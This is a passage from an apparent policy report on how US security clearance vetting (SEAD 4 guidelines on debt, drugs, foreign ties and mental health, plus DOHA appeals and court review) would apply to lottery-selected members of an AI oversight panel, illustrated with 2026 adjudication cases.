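Officials very rarely refuse a clearance on psychological grounds. DCSA's fact sheet *Mental Health and Security Clearances* (2020) covers 2,361,717 Defense Department clearance actions between 2012 and 2018. Psychological issues came up in 46,985 of them. Officials refused or revoked only 12 clearances on psychological grounds alone, about one in 200,000 actions. (The percentage printed on the fact sheet is ten times too high.) Another 380 people who had both psychological concerns and other problems were refused a clearance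 or lost one. Together, these cases make up less than 1% of those in which a psychological issue came up, which is the more useful comparison for somebody who has one.

Later counts differ but lead to the same conclusion. DCSA's *Mental Health and your Security Clearance Eligibility* (2022) reported 62 refusals or revocations for psychological concerns in 5.4 million actions from 2012 to 2020. The agency probably changed how it counts, since two more years could hardly have doubled the number of actions. The Department of War's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances* lists 1,165 in more than 7.7 million cases from 2013 to 2023, apparently including people who had other problems too. Officials did not refuse or revoke any of those clearances solely because the person had sought care. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By The Numbers* (2024), summarizing a Military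 Times article, noted that officials cited drugs, alcohol and money more often than psychological conditions.

These figures should reassure most panelists, but they cover soldiers, civil servants and contractors. Military recruits have already passed a medical examination, and people who feared the mental health questions may never have applied for a cleared job. A lottery would select some people these figures leave out.

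### Bars set by Congress

Adjudicators have much less freedom in a few situations. A 2008 law known as the Bond Amendment forbids agencies from clearing anyone who currently uses controlled drugs unlawfully or is addicted to them. No official can waive this rule for any level of clearance.

The same law sets three more bars, which apply only to SCI, special access programs and Restricted Data. One excludes people who received a prison sentence of more than a year and served at least a year of it. The others exclude people who were dishonorably discharged and people whom a court or agency has declared mentally incompetent. An agency can waive these bars if the adjudicator would otherwise have approved the person. It must justify each waiver in writing and report its waivers every year.

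A panelist who left prison thirty years ago might therefore get an ordinary Secret or Top Secret clearance and still need a waiver to read intelligence reports on foreign AI programs. Adjudicators note the bar in the person's record even when nobody has asked for such access. If the panel is likely to need SCI, its organizers should ask for the waiver early, or some members could have to leave the room while the others read the reports.

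### Warnings, conditions and missing checks

If a problem is too minor to justify a refusal, the adjudicator can recommend approval with a warning that the clearance may be revoked if there are further incidents. For more serious problems, SEAD 4 allows several exceptions to the normal standard.

An agency can grant eligibility on conditions when an applicant has only partly resolved a problem. It might require regular financial statements, counseling or extra monitoring, or restrict what the person may see. It can also grant a waiver despite a substantial problem that would normally lead to a refusal, but only if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the risk. An agency might make that case for a scientist with rare skills. The case would be harder to make for a panelist who could be replaced by lottery, unless Congress declared that a representative panel itself benefits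 the country.

Agencies can also approve someone despite a significant gap in the investigation, which SEAD 4 calls a deviation. The gap might be six months of the last five years that investigators could not cover at all, or a missing step such as the interview or financial review. This could help a panelist who had spent a year traveling, or whose former employer had closed. It would be a poor way to save time on a whole panel, because deviations go into the government's clearance databases and would give critics an easy reason to distrust the panel's members.

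### Automated approval

Software already makes some of the simpler decisions. It applies fixed "business rules", leaving adjudicators more time for complex files. DCSA's *e-Adjudication* describes an automated service for Tier 1 cases (low-risk jobs) and Tier 3 cases (which include Secret clearances). It does not mention Top Secret cases.

Electronic adjudication is much older than the current enthusiasm for AI. DVIDS, a military news service, reported around 2010 that the Defense Department had decided 110,000 cases electronically, or 24% of its Secret applications. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the current service, eVetting, gets people to work weeks faster than a manual review. The council had planned for every agency to adopt it by October 2026, but in the summer many still had not.

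This could help a panel that needed only Secret clearances, at least for members with nothing troubling in their files. If the panel needed Top Secret clearances, a person would probably read every file.

### Does the standard predict who will leak?

The government assumes that the conduct listed in the guidelines is connected to the risk of a leak, and does not have to prove the connection in each case. Harvey stated that the guidelines "presume a nexus" between the two, and that decisions involve some extrapolation about potential risk. SEAD 4 states that lying during vetting "may be predictive" of a person's willingness or ability to protect national security, but cites no data for this.

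Good data would be hard to get. The people the government refuses never see the secrets, so nobody can find out whether they would have kept them. Researchers could compare cleared people who leaked with cleared people who did not, but there are few leakers to study, and vetting has already kept many of the applicants with the worst records out of both groups.

Because leaks are rare, refusing everyone who shows even a useful warning sign would wrongly exclude many people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a million would leak, and 30% of them have serious debts, compared with 10% of everyone else. People with serious debts would then be nearly four times as likely to leak as people without them. But refusing them all would stop 30 leakers, miss the other 70, and turn away nearly 100,000 people who would have kept the secrets.

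The National Security Law Firm's *Most People Encounter SEAD-4 Too Late—and Misunderstand It Immediately* argues that the guidelines tell adjudicators how to justify a decision but leave the decision itself to them. The firm sells its services to applicants, so it has an interest in making the process sound treacherous. Still, a test based on "common sense" leaves room for two adjudicators to disagree about the same file, and the more they disagree, the less reliably their decisions can predict how applicants will behave.

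Better records would help settle the matter. In 2026 GAO, the audit office of Congress, recommended that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) start checking whether agencies' clearance data are reliable. ODNI raised concerns but did not explicitly agree or disagree.

Defenders of the standard can reply that it was never meant to forecast espionage. DOHA's Appeal Board, which Harvey quoted, has said that the financial guideline concerns both the danger that a debtor will sell secrets and the self-control and judgment people need to follow tedious security rules every day. Defenders can also argue that caution makes sense even when the evidence is weak, because a leak could do far more damage than the refusal of one applicant.

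That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it does not show that the guidelines identify the right people. The case seems strongest for Guideline E, because the system depends on cleared people to report their own problems, and an applicant who lies on the form has already failed to do that. The link is much less direct for an old debt or an arrest. Strict vetting would probably exclude some people from the panel who would have kept every secret, and nobody can say how many leaks it would prevent.

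### No revision since 2017

On its *Trusted Workforce 2.0* page, the Trump administration calls the older approach to vetting "inadequate" in the face of new technology and threats. But its reforms have focused on forms, investigations and monitoring. The Performance Accountability Council did not include new adjudicative guidelines among the changes it reported in summer 2026, so the June 2017 guidelines still appear to be in force.

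The 2017 revision was modest and slow. Kyzer (2017), in *New security clearance requirements issued*, listed new rules on dual citizenship, a broader definition of drug misuse, and allowances for victims of identity theft and predatory lending. Charles Sowell, an intelligence official quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, told Congress in 2012 that a revision was under way and that his office expected to issue it. The new guidelines took effect about five years later. If Congress wanted a different standard for panelists, it would do better to write one into the law creating the panel than to wait for the next revision.

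## Debt, drug use and foreign ties

A lottery for an AI oversight panel would select some people who owe money, some who use cannabis and some with close family abroad. Current illegal drug use rules out a clearance, but adjudicators can excuse most other problems involving debt, drugs or foreign ties. Applicants can improve their chances by repaying a debt or giving up cannabis, though they can do much less about where their family lives.

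### Debt and unpaid taxes

Under the Security Executive Agent's Guideline F, debt is a concern because debtors may sell secrets or lack self-control, and because unpaid bills may be a sign of a gambling or drinking problem. Unexplained wealth is also a concern because it may come from crime, including espionage.

The guideline has no dollar limit. An applicant can fail because they cannot pay their debts or because they choose not to. Adjudicators also look for a history of missed payments, spending well beyond income, fraud, borrowing to gamble, and failure to file tax returns or pay tax. A large debt is not a problem in itself. In a case that reached DOHA in 2026, the judge did not count an applicant's $236,442 in student loans against her because she had not fallen behind.

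An applicant with money problems can point to several mitigating conditions:

- the problem is old or rare, or arose in circumstances that are unlikely to recur
- the cause was largely beyond the applicant's control, such as a layoff, a medical emergency, a divorce or identity theft, and they acted responsibly afterwards
- a legitimate credit counselor is helping, and the problem is clearly coming under control
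- the applicant has started to repay creditors in good faith and is keeping it up
- the applicant has reasonable grounds to dispute the debt, and documents to support them
- the applicant has agreed a plan with the tax authorities and is following it

The nurse with the old credit card debt would meet the first and fourth of these conditions. She repaid all $2,300 within eight months, years before anyone asked her to apply for a clearance. An adjudicator would be very unlikely to refuse her over it, provided she lists it on the form.

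#### An engineer with a $362,400 tax bill

The applicant with the student loans was a 44-year-old software engineer at a defense contractor. She and her husband had lost about $200,000 on a business that failed because of the pandemic and a licensing problem. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00569* (Harvey, 2026), the government alleged that she owed about $362,400 in federal tax for 2018 to 2022 and had not filed federal returns for two years or state returns for five.

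In June 2025 DCSA sent her a statement of reasons, a letter explaining why the government proposes to refuse a clearance. At about the same time she began paying the tax authorities $250 a month, though they had earlier wanted about $2,300. At $250 a month, she would have needed 120 years to pay the alleged debt, even without interest. She earned about $144,000 a year, had about $70,000 in savings, and could have borrowed about $150,000 more against her home.

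Her tax preparer believed that she owed far less, and had filed amended returns that put the tax due for 2018 to 2024 at about $20,000, before refunds of $11,700. But the preparer did not explain the difference, the judge never saw the amended returns, and the tax authorities were still reviewing some of them when the case closed.

Harvey accepted that identity theft had delayed her 2022 returns, and gave her some credit for the failed business and the monthly payments. But she had not shown that she could not have filed and paid sooner, so he refused her a clearance in April 2026. He added that she might well get one later if she put more effort into resolving her taxes.

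If the preparer's figures are right, the engineer lost her clearance partly over a debt that was mostly an error. Her late returns would still have been a problem. Harvey cited a 2016 case in which DOHA's Appeal Board overturned a clearance because the applicant had filed three years of returns late, even though he was due a refund of at least $1,000 for each year. The board's view is that people who ignore tax deadlines may also ignore security rules, and that a clearance case is meant to judge their reliability, not to collect what they owe.

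Panelists with missing tax returns should file them before submitting their clearance forms, even if they expect a refund. Some may not realize that a late return can affect their clearance when they owe no tax.

#### Repaying before the government asks

A smaller debt can be just as damaging if the applicant responds badly. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02091*, Blazewick (2026) refused a clearance to a 53-year-old military retiree with three master's degrees. The government alleged that he had nine unpaid debts totaling $50,076. He had reported no financial problems on his 2023 form, and when an investigator confronted him, he said he had not known about the debts.

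He received his statement of reasons in November 2024. In February 2025 he joined a debt relief program that charged him $416 a month, and he made ten payments on time. He also paid off one small debt. But Blazewick saw no evidence that the program had passed any of his money to the creditors.

His explanations did not match the dates, either. He blamed the pandemic for a debt he had last paid in December 2019, before the virus reached the United States, and for two accounts he opened in 2021. He disputed four debts totaling almost $17,000 without supporting documents. His latest credit report also showed new unpaid accounts. Several colleagues praised his integrity, but this did not change the outcome.

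The government also made a mistake in this case, alleging that he owed $1,147 on a debt his credit report listed as $315. An applicant who receives a statement of reasons should check every figure in it against a recent credit report.

In August 2026 another DOHA judge cleared a 37-year-old analyst and Army veteran with four unpaid debts of about $32,787 (Ross 2026, *ISCR Case No. 26-00136*). He admitted that he had managed his money badly after leaving the Army. For a while he had considered waiting for the debts to drop off his credit report. His father, who lived with him, then developed brain cancer, which strained his finances further.

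In late 2025 the veteran decided to pay his debts. He sold a car for $13,000 to help clear a separate loan of about $16,000 at 23.99% interest. The government had also raised his disability rating, which increased his monthly benefits and cut his health insurance and property tax costs. He testified that he now had about $4,000 a month to spare. By the time the case closed, he had settled the two smallest debts and begun paying $500 a month on the largest, which was $25,847. He had not yet paid the fourth.

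That was enough under an Appeal Board ruling Ross quoted, which says applicants do not have to clear every debt, or even pay all their creditors at the same time. They need a credible plan and must have taken significant steps to carry it out.

Ross stressed that the veteran had made his plan before he received his statement of reasons in March 2026. Blazewick criticized the retiree for waiting until months after receiving his. But every repayment Ross dated for the veteran also came after the statement, and the main evidence for the earlier plan was the veteran's own testimony. A stricter judge might have refused him, but his plan was easier to believe than the retiree's because he had no new debts and could show where the money would come from.

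The amounts owed in these cases are therefore a poor guide to the outcome. The woman who lied about her taxes owed more than the veteran, yet Harvey excused the debt itself. The organizers of a panel could offer everyone on the shortlist a free credit report and a session with a nonprofit credit counselor, so that they could find forgotten debts and start repaying them before an investigator asked.

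### Drug use

Guideline H treats drug use as a security concern because drugs can impair judgment and because people who break drug laws may break other rules. It covers illegal drugs, misuse of prescription medicines, and other substances taken to get intoxicated. Grounds for concern include possessing, buying or selling drugs, a positive drug test, a diagnosis of substance use disorder, and failure to complete prescribed treatment.

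Adjudicators care a great deal about whether someone intends to keep using drugs. An applicant who says they will, or who doesn't convincingly commit to stopping, gives the government a separate ground for refusal. Using drugs while holding a clearance is another.

Past drug use is much easier to excuse if it was rare or long ago. Applicants with more recent or regular use can admit the problem and show a pattern of abstinence. SEAD 4 suggests that they stop spending time with people who use drugs, avoid the places where they used them, and sign a statement promising to abstain and acknowledging that any further use is grounds for revoking the clearance. Completing a treatment program can also help if a medical professional gives a favorable prognosis. Abuse of a medicine that a doctor prescribed during a severe or long illness can also be excused if the abuse has ended.

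SEAD 4 does not specify how long applicants must abstain from drugs. It defines an addict for the purposes of the Bond Amendment, which bars current drug users, but does not state how long after their last use someone stops being an "unlawful user". Panelists who use cannabis would be wise to stop as soon as they enter the lottery, rather than when the form arrives.

#### Marijuana and state law

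Many applicants use marijuana legally under their state's law. In a 2014 memorandum, the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that changes in state law had not altered the clearance guidelines. A second memorandum, in December 2021, was more helpful to applicants. *ISCR Case No. 25-00950* (Driskill, 2026) summarizes it as saying that past recreational use remains relevant but does not decide a case, and that agencies must weigh it against the rest of the person's life.

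Someone who bought cannabis from a licensed shop in Colorado four years ago and hasn't used it since has a good chance of getting a clearance. The 2021 memorandum helps current users much less.

Driskill's own case involved a 55-year-old Air Force veteran who had worked for a defense contractor since 2017. On his November 2024 form, he wrote that he had used marijuana "rarely" since August 2017. The next month he told an investigator that he used it two or three times a year, usually after races. He shared it with his wife at home and bought it from local dispensaries.

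In July 2025 he answered written questions from the government and gave a different account. He said that he had first used marijuana in 1985, that he used it monthly, and that he had used it that month. He knew it was illegal under federal law, and he intended to continue.

He asked for a decision on the written record, without a hearing, and did not respond when the government sent him its evidence. Driskill refused him a clearance in February 2026 because his drug use was recent and regular, he had not tried to stop, and he had continued despite knowing the law. Without a hearing, he also lost the chance to persuade the judge in person that he was sincere, though that would probably have been difficult while he still planned to use the drug.

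The government did not accuse him of lying, even though his accounts differed, but it might accuse a panelist whose answers changed as much.

#### Medical marijuana moves to Schedule III

Federal law divides controlled drugs into five schedules, and Schedule I is the most restricted. The Justice Department (2026) announced on April 23 that it was moving some marijuana products to Schedule III, following an executive order President Trump signed the previous December. The change covers products containing marijuana that the Food and Drug Administration has approved, and those regulated under a state medical marijuana license. Recreational marijuana stayed in Schedule I, even where a state allows shops to sell it.

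This made little difference to clearances. Arnold & Porter's *Any Re-Leaf for Security Clearance Holders and Applicants* (2026) explains that Guideline H uses the federal definition of "controlled substance", which includes all five schedules, so a drug that moves from Schedule I to Schedule III is still covered. The law firm concludes that applicants and clearance holders still may not use medical marijuana, even in states that permit it.

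That conclusion may be correct, but it does not follow from the definition alone. Doctors prescribe many controlled drugs, and patients who take them as directed are not misusing them under Guideline H. Someone with a state medical marijuana card could argue that their use is now lawful in the same way. John Berry, the clearance lawyer, wrote on ClearanceJobs that marijuana "remains illegal for non-medical use under federal law", which seems to leave room for this argument. But he also expected adjudicators to keep asking how recently and how often an applicant had used it, and whether they meant to continue. A panelist would take a considerable risk by relying on a medical card before the Director of National Intelligence or DOHA has accepted the argument.

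#### The wider rescheduling proposal

The Justice Department has also proposed moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III. Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026) gives June 29 as the start of the hearing on the proposal, before a Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) judge. The judge, Derek Julius, can only recommend a decision. Terry Cole, the head of the DEA, makes the final one, according to NOTUS's *The DEA Makes the Case to Take It Easy on Marijuana*.

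The case has moved slowly since then. At the request of three parties that oppose the change, Julius paused it on September 29 to consider whether to admit a GAO report on how the government schedules drugs. The report found that the DEA had agreed with the health department in all 84 cases that reached a final decision. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, pointed out that the report made no finding about cannabis.

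In October Julius refused to reopen the hearing for testimony on the report but let the parties submit more briefs, according to *Judge Denies Opponents' Request To Reopen Rescheduling Hearing* (2026) by NORML, which campaigns for marijuana reform. Both sides had filed their final briefs by November 6. Angell (2026) reported in *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* that the judge had not yet ruled.

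Opponents are also challenging the April order in a federal appeals court. Law360's *DC Circ. Declines To Halt DOJ's Cannabis Rescheduling* reports that the court refused to suspend the order while it considers the case, so the change for medical marijuana remains in effect for now.

Even if Cole approves the wider proposal, most panelists who use cannabis will gain very little, because the drug will still be on one of the five schedules and recreational use will still be illegal. Adjudicators would have to treat it differently if Congress removed it from the schedules or the government rewrote SEAD 4. Berry noted that the President could order an exception for marijuana, but nobody had proposed one when he wrote in the spring.

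### Relatives, property and citizenship abroad

Foreign ties can count against people who have done nothing wrong. Under Guideline B, the government worries that an applicant's loyalties may be divided, or that someone abroad could use a relative, friend, business or property to pressure them. For example, a foreign security service might threaten an applicant's mother or offer to pay for her medical treatment.

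#### Family and friends

Contact with relatives abroad raises a concern only if it creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation. Adjudicators consider how close the relationship is, what the relative does and which country the relative lives in. Under SEAD 4, which does not list dangerous countries, they consider whether a country is known to target Americans to obtain secrets and whether it is associated with a risk of terrorism.

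The nurse travels to Bogotá to see her mother-in-law, so she could hardly call the relationship casual. Her best argument would be that she is unlikely ever to have to choose between her mother-in-law and the United States. An adjudicator should readily accept that if the mother-in-law is a retired shopkeeper, but would want to know much more if she works for the Colombian defense ministry.

The nurse could also point to her deep and longstanding ties to the United States, such as her marriage to a US citizen and her career at two American hospitals. Under SEAD 4, people with strong enough ties can be expected to put American interests first. Her husband's brother in Medellín should matter much less than her mother-in-law, because adjudicators can disregard casual and infrequent contact.

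A panelist whose parents live in China would have a much harder case. US officials regard China as a major intelligence threat, and a panel that oversees AI could handle secrets that the Chinese government would badly want. Even a completely loyal panelist may be unable to remove officials' doubts. An agency could perhaps clear them but bar them from seeing certain files.

Applicants may also have to answer questions about the people they live with, regardless of citizenship, if sharing a home creates a heightened risk. A student with a foreign roommate might need to explain who the roommate is and what connections they have. Unauthorized association with a suspected foreign agent is much more serious, as is behavior on a trip abroad that someone could use to pressure the applicant.

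Concealing a foreign tie can hurt a person's case for a clearance more than the tie itself, because failing to report one when required is a separate concern under Guideline B.

#### Homes and businesses

Property, investments and business interests in another country raise a concern if they are substantial enough that someone could use them to pressure the applicant. Adjudicators can discount them if they are routine or worth too little to create a conflict. A retired teacher who owns a third of her late grandmother's apartment in Lisbon probably wouldn't be refused a clearance because of it. Someone with most of their savings in a factory that a foreign government could close would find it much harder to resolve the concern.

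#### Dual citizenship

Under Guideline C, which deals with foreign preference, dual citizenship does not by itself disqualify an applicant from getting a clearance. The government needs objective evidence that it conflicts with American interests, or that the applicant tried to hide it. The same applies to people who exercise their rights as citizens of another country, for example by voting there.

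The guideline lists acquiring another citizenship as a possible problem, but the directive says elsewhere that applying for a foreign citizenship is not disqualifying without a conflict or concealment. A panelist who recently claimed an Irish passport through a grandparent should report it and use their American passport whenever they enter or leave the United States, because failing to do either can raise a concern.

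It is more serious to work for a foreign government, serve in its military, run for office there, or use a foreign citizenship to protect money in violation of American law. Applicants can often mitigate these concerns too. Exercising the rights or meeting the obligations of a foreign citizenship, such as compulsory military service at 18, counts for less if it happened before the person became an American citizen. It can also help if the country poses little threat, or if the applicant is willing to give up a foreign citizenship that conflicts with American interests.

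#### An uneven burden

SEAD 4 states that the government does not discriminate on the basis of national origin. Its defenders can point out that Guideline B applies to anyone a foreign government could pressure, wherever they were born. The nurse has to answer questions about Colombia because of her marriage.

But in practice, immigrants and their children will face these questions more often than other Americans, and may find them harder to answer. The veteran with four debts could prove his progress with receipts, but people can't easily document that a foreign government will leave their parents alone. Investigators may also have trouble checking, since they can't reach relatives abroad for an ordinary background interview.

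### How many people would be refused

Many more Americans have these problems than would fail vetting because of them. According to federal health data reported by NOTUS, 21.4 million people use cannabis daily or almost daily, equivalent to about 8% of the country's adults. A random group of 100 adults might therefore include about eight people who use it that often, as well as others who use it less.

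None of the eight could get a clearance while they kept using the drug illegally. But some would give it up for a seat on the panel, and others would decline the invitation before the government decided on their clearance. A few might use it for medical reasons and have to choose between their treatment and the seat. The 8% figure is a reasonable estimate of how many people would face an immediate obstacle, but not of how many the government would eventually refuse.

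Refusals are even harder to estimate from figures on debt. A survey can show how many people have missed a payment, but a decision under Guideline F depends on why they missed it and what they did next. The nurse, the veteran and the retiree would all be counted as having had a debt in collection, but only the retiree was refused over his debts. An adjudicator would probably need a few minutes to deal with the nurse's debt.

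Counts of people born abroad have a similar weakness, because a birthplace doesn't show whether a foreign government could put pressure on someone's relatives. These counts would include immigrants with no close family left in their home country, and noncitizens, who normally could not get a clearance. They would leave out US-born Americans who have married into foreign families.

Even successful applicants may wait a long time. Harvey excused other applicants' debts in *ISCR Case No. 25-01124* (2026) and *ISCR Case No. 25-00606* (2026), but the applicant in the second case had filled in the questionnaire more than two years before the decision. The table compares these two cases with three of the others.

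| Case | Problem | Questionnaire | Decision | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey, 25-00606 | Money | January 2024 | Granted, March 2026 | 26 months |
| Harvey, 25-01124 | Money | September 2024 | Granted, June 2026 | Nearly 21 months |
| Ross, 26-00136 | Debt | July 2025 | Granted, August 2026 | Nearly 13 months |
| Harvey, 25-00569 | Taxes | August 2024 | Refused, April 2026 | Nearly 21 months |
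| Driskill, 25-00950 | Marijuana | November 2024 | Refused, February 2026 | About 15 months |

These contested cases went to a judge, so they took much longer than an application in which an adjudicator accepts the first explanation. But they show what could happen to a panelist whose problem was serious enough for a statement of reasons and who turned out to be acceptable. If the panel's terms lasted two years, the applicant in the slowest case would have missed an entire term.

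Much of the delay can be outside the applicant's control. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00472* (Dorsey, 2026), the applicant answered the statement of reasons within two weeks, in July 2025, but the case did not reach a judge until the end of January 2026. The applicant won in April, nine months after the government issued the statement. The federal shutdown may explain part of the wait, because DOHA's judges were on furlough from October 1 to November 12.

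## Refusals, appeals and the limits of court review

No agency publishes a current refusal rate for security clearances, so a panel's organizers could not look up how many of the people they drew would be refused. The available figures are old and cover only parts of the system. Jones collected them from government documents in *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (July 2026), written for ClearedJobs.Net, a job board for people with clearances.

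### How often the government refuses

In fiscal 2021, DCSA adjudicators closed 836,461 cases and recorded 1,810 refusals and revocations, or about 0.2%. The share of new applicants who were refused could have been much higher, because the total also includes decisions about suitability for federal jobs, decisions about credentials, and alerts about people who already had clearances.

DCSA also counted about 16,380 preliminary letters telling people it intended to refuse or revoke a clearance, nine times the number of refusals and revocations. It did not explain the difference. Some recipients presumably resolved the government's concerns, while others may have changed jobs or still been waiting for a decision when the year ended.

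Several intelligence agencies had far higher refusal rates. In fiscal 2015, the last year for which ODNI published rates for named agencies, the CIA refused 8.5% of initial cases. The rate was 7.0% at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and 6.1% at the National Security Agency, but 0.0% at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The FBI and the State Department each reported 0.1%, but ODNI noted that they may drop people during a separate suitability review without counting them as refusals. The FBI's low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean it was more lenient than the CIA.

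ODNI then stopped naming the agencies, and in its fiscal 2019 report it blanked out the refusal figures. Since December 2019 Congress has required ODNI to report how many decisions go against applicants. But the reports go to four congressional committees, and ODNI has not published one since April 2020.

An October 2017 letter to the House Oversight Committee gives the best breakdown of the reasons for refusals. The director of the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor, listed 486 contractor employees who had lost their cases so far that year. Money was a ground in 378 of these refusals (78%), personal conduct in 102, drug use in 66, criminal conduct in 63, foreign influence in 33 and psychological conditions in two. Some people failed on several grounds, so these numbers add up to more than 486.

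The letter does not show how likely applicants with debts are to fail, because it omits how many of them passed. It also covers an unusual group, since all 486 people had received a decision on an interim clearance between 2014 and 2016.

Newer data might not be much more reliable. GAO checked 305 of ODNI's clearance statistics for one quarter of fiscal 2024 and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had reported 839 decisions on Top Secret clearances for contractors, but GAO found only 142 in the agency's case records.

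### Why the public's refusal rate could be different

The people in these figures are not a random sample of adults, because employers chose them, often after checking references and criminal records. A contractor has little reason to hire someone who seems unlikely to get the clearance the job requires, and people who expect to fail can avoid jobs that need one. A lottery would remove the employer's selection, but people could still screen themselves out by declining the invitation.

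DCSA's count also includes people who had already passed vetting. For these reasons, the refusal rate among panelists would probably be higher than 0.2%. The CIA's 8.5% is no more reliable as an estimate, because the CIA vets people for unusually sensitive work.

A group of 100 panelists would probably have no refusals at DCSA's rate, but would have eight or nine at the CIA's. The organizers could get a better estimate by putting a small random group of volunteers through vetting before setting the size of the reserve list.

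### Contesting a refusal

After a contractor employee receives a statement of reasons, the case follows the procedure in the Department of Defense's directive *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), which DOHA's judges still apply.

Suppose DCSA proposed to refuse the nurse because of her mother-in-law in Bogotá. She would have to get her answer to DOHA within 20 days of receiving the statement. In it, she would have to admit or deny each allegation separately, under oath, and request a hearing if she wanted one. If she missed the deadline without an extension, the government could close her case and refuse the clearance.

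If there is no hearing, a judge decides the case from the documents. The government sends the applicant its evidence, and the applicant has 30 days to respond. This process suits an applicant whose defense consists of receipts and tax records.

At a hearing, the nurse could bring a lawyer or another representative, call witnesses, and question the government's witnesses. The hearing would be open to the public unless she asked to close it or the judge had good cause to. The government would have to present evidence for any facts she disputed, but she would bear what the directive calls "the ultimate burden of persuasion". She would be unlikely to dispute that her mother-in-law lives in Colombia, so most of the argument would be about how much risk that creates.

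The judge may also consider classified records that the applicant cannot see and statements from confidential informants whom the applicant cannot question. The applicant receives only a summary, as detailed as national security permits. In these cases only the Secretary of Defense or the head of another agency can make the final decision to refuse, and that official must review the file personally.

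#### The Appeal Board

Either side can appeal the judge's decision to DOHA's Appeal Board. The side appealing must file notice within 15 days of the decision and a written argument within 45 days of it. The other side then has 20 days to reply. The directive sets no deadline for the board's ruling.

The appeal board accepts no new evidence, so an applicant who pays off a debt after losing cannot use the payment on appeal. The board checks whether the evidence reasonably supports the judge's findings, whether the judge followed the rules, and whether the conclusions were arbitrary or contrary to law. It defers to the judge on which witnesses were believable. The board can uphold the decision, reverse it or send the case back to a judge.

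Applicants who are refused a clearance cannot reapply for a year after the first decision against them, and even then an employer has to submit the application. A panelist with a one-year term could therefore not reapply in time to serve.

#### Gaps in the procedure

A panelist might not have the right to a DOHA hearing. The Department of Defense directive mainly covers people who need a clearance for a private-sector job, along with a few others, such as volunteers whom the Red Cross nominates to serve with the military overseas. A panelist employed by a cleared research institute would be covered. Someone appointed as a special government employee probably would not be, and would have to rely on the written reasons and review that Executive Order 12968 provides.

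The directive does not cover SCI or special access programs either. A panelist could win at DOHA and still have to argue for access to an intelligence agency's reports under that agency's own procedure.

A case also normally stops if the applicant no longer needs access and the hearing has not begun. If the panel gave the nurse's seat to a substitute while she waited, her case could end with the allegations against her unresolved. Congress could fix these problems by giving every panelist the right to a hearing and letting them finish the case even if they have been replaced.

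### Two refusals in 2026

In *ISCR Case No. 25-00965*, Foreman (2026) refused a clearance to a 45-year-old test mechanic nearly four years and seven months after he applied. The mechanic had held a clearance since 2018, so his case does not directly show how long a first application takes.

A month before he filled in the form, he was hospitalized after a suicide attempt. He later stopped attending follow-up appointments because of the cost. In April 2024 a psychologist diagnosed major depressive disorder and judged his ability to perform national security duties to be poor. He also had 16 unpaid debts totaling about $16,209. Foreman found it encouraging that the applicant now seemed to handle stress better, but the applicant was not in treatment, no professional had given him a favorable prognosis, and he had not resolved any of the debts.

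Foreman's ruling states that the mechanic joined a debt program in November 2025 "after the hearing", but the hearing took place the following April. An error helps an applicant on appeal only if it was harmful, and this one may not have been, because the mechanic had still waited until after the statement of reasons to join.

*ISCR Case No. 25-01267* (Harvey, 2026) concerned a 35-year-old materials specialist who seems to have been applying for the first time. He had seven unpaid debts totaling $16,516, owed about $24,864 in federal tax, and had missed several years of tax returns. He had also concealed on his form that an employer had fired him for failing a marijuana test. He told an investigator about the test six months later, and Harvey decided the personal conduct issues in the specialist's favor. But Harvey refused the clearance on financial grounds, because the specialist had no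 payment plan for his taxes and sent no documents before or after the hearing.

| Stage | Mechanic (Foreman) | Materials specialist (Harvey) |
|---|---|---|
| Application | October 23, 2021 | May 8, 2024 |
| Statement of reasons | September 9, 2025 | March 6, 2026 |
| Applicant's answer | September 22, 2025 | March 14, 2026 |
| Government ready for the hearing | January 16, 2026 | April 27, 2026 |
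| Case assigned to a judge | March 6, 2026 | May 4, 2026 |
| Hearing | April 21, 2026 | June 10, 2026 |
| Refusal | May 20, 2026 | July 17, 2026 |

The government took more than 46 months to issue the mechanic's statement of reasons and nearly 22 months to issue the specialist's. The rest of the process took about eight months for the mechanic and four for the specialist. Most of the delay came before either man had any allegations to answer, though faster hearings would still help.

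### What courts will review

Someone who loses at DOHA can go to court, but judges almost never consider whether the government should have granted the clearance. The main reason is *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, describes in detail *Egan* and later rulings by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

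Egan lost his job at a naval facility after the Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal record. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. The Supreme Court held that the board could not reconsider the clearance decision itself. The Court reasoned that a clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and that making it requires expertise in protecting secrets, which an outside board lacks. The board could still check whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required one, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

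The D.C. Circuit has since applied similar reasoning to the courts. In *Lee*, it refused to consider constitutional challenges to individual clearance decisions because judges had no workable standard for reviewing them. But it said this was true "at least absent congressional action to restrict executive discretion", so Congress may be able to give judges a standard to apply.

Courts are more willing to examine how the government reached its decision. In *Greenberg* (1993), the D.C. Circuit allowed federal employees to argue that some vetting questions violated their rights to privacy and against self-incrimination. In *Rattigan* (2012), it held that an FBI employee could sue for discrimination if colleagues had prompted a security review by reporting information they knew to be false. The court could decide whether they had lied without deciding whether he was a security risk.

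Delay may also be hard to challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026) describes a man who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for his earlier complaints of disability discrimination. In April the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, upheld the dismissal of his lawsuit but changed the legal theory. It called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", meaning that the court had the power to hear the case but *Egan* restricted what it could review.

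### Clearances withdrawn from lawyers and former officials

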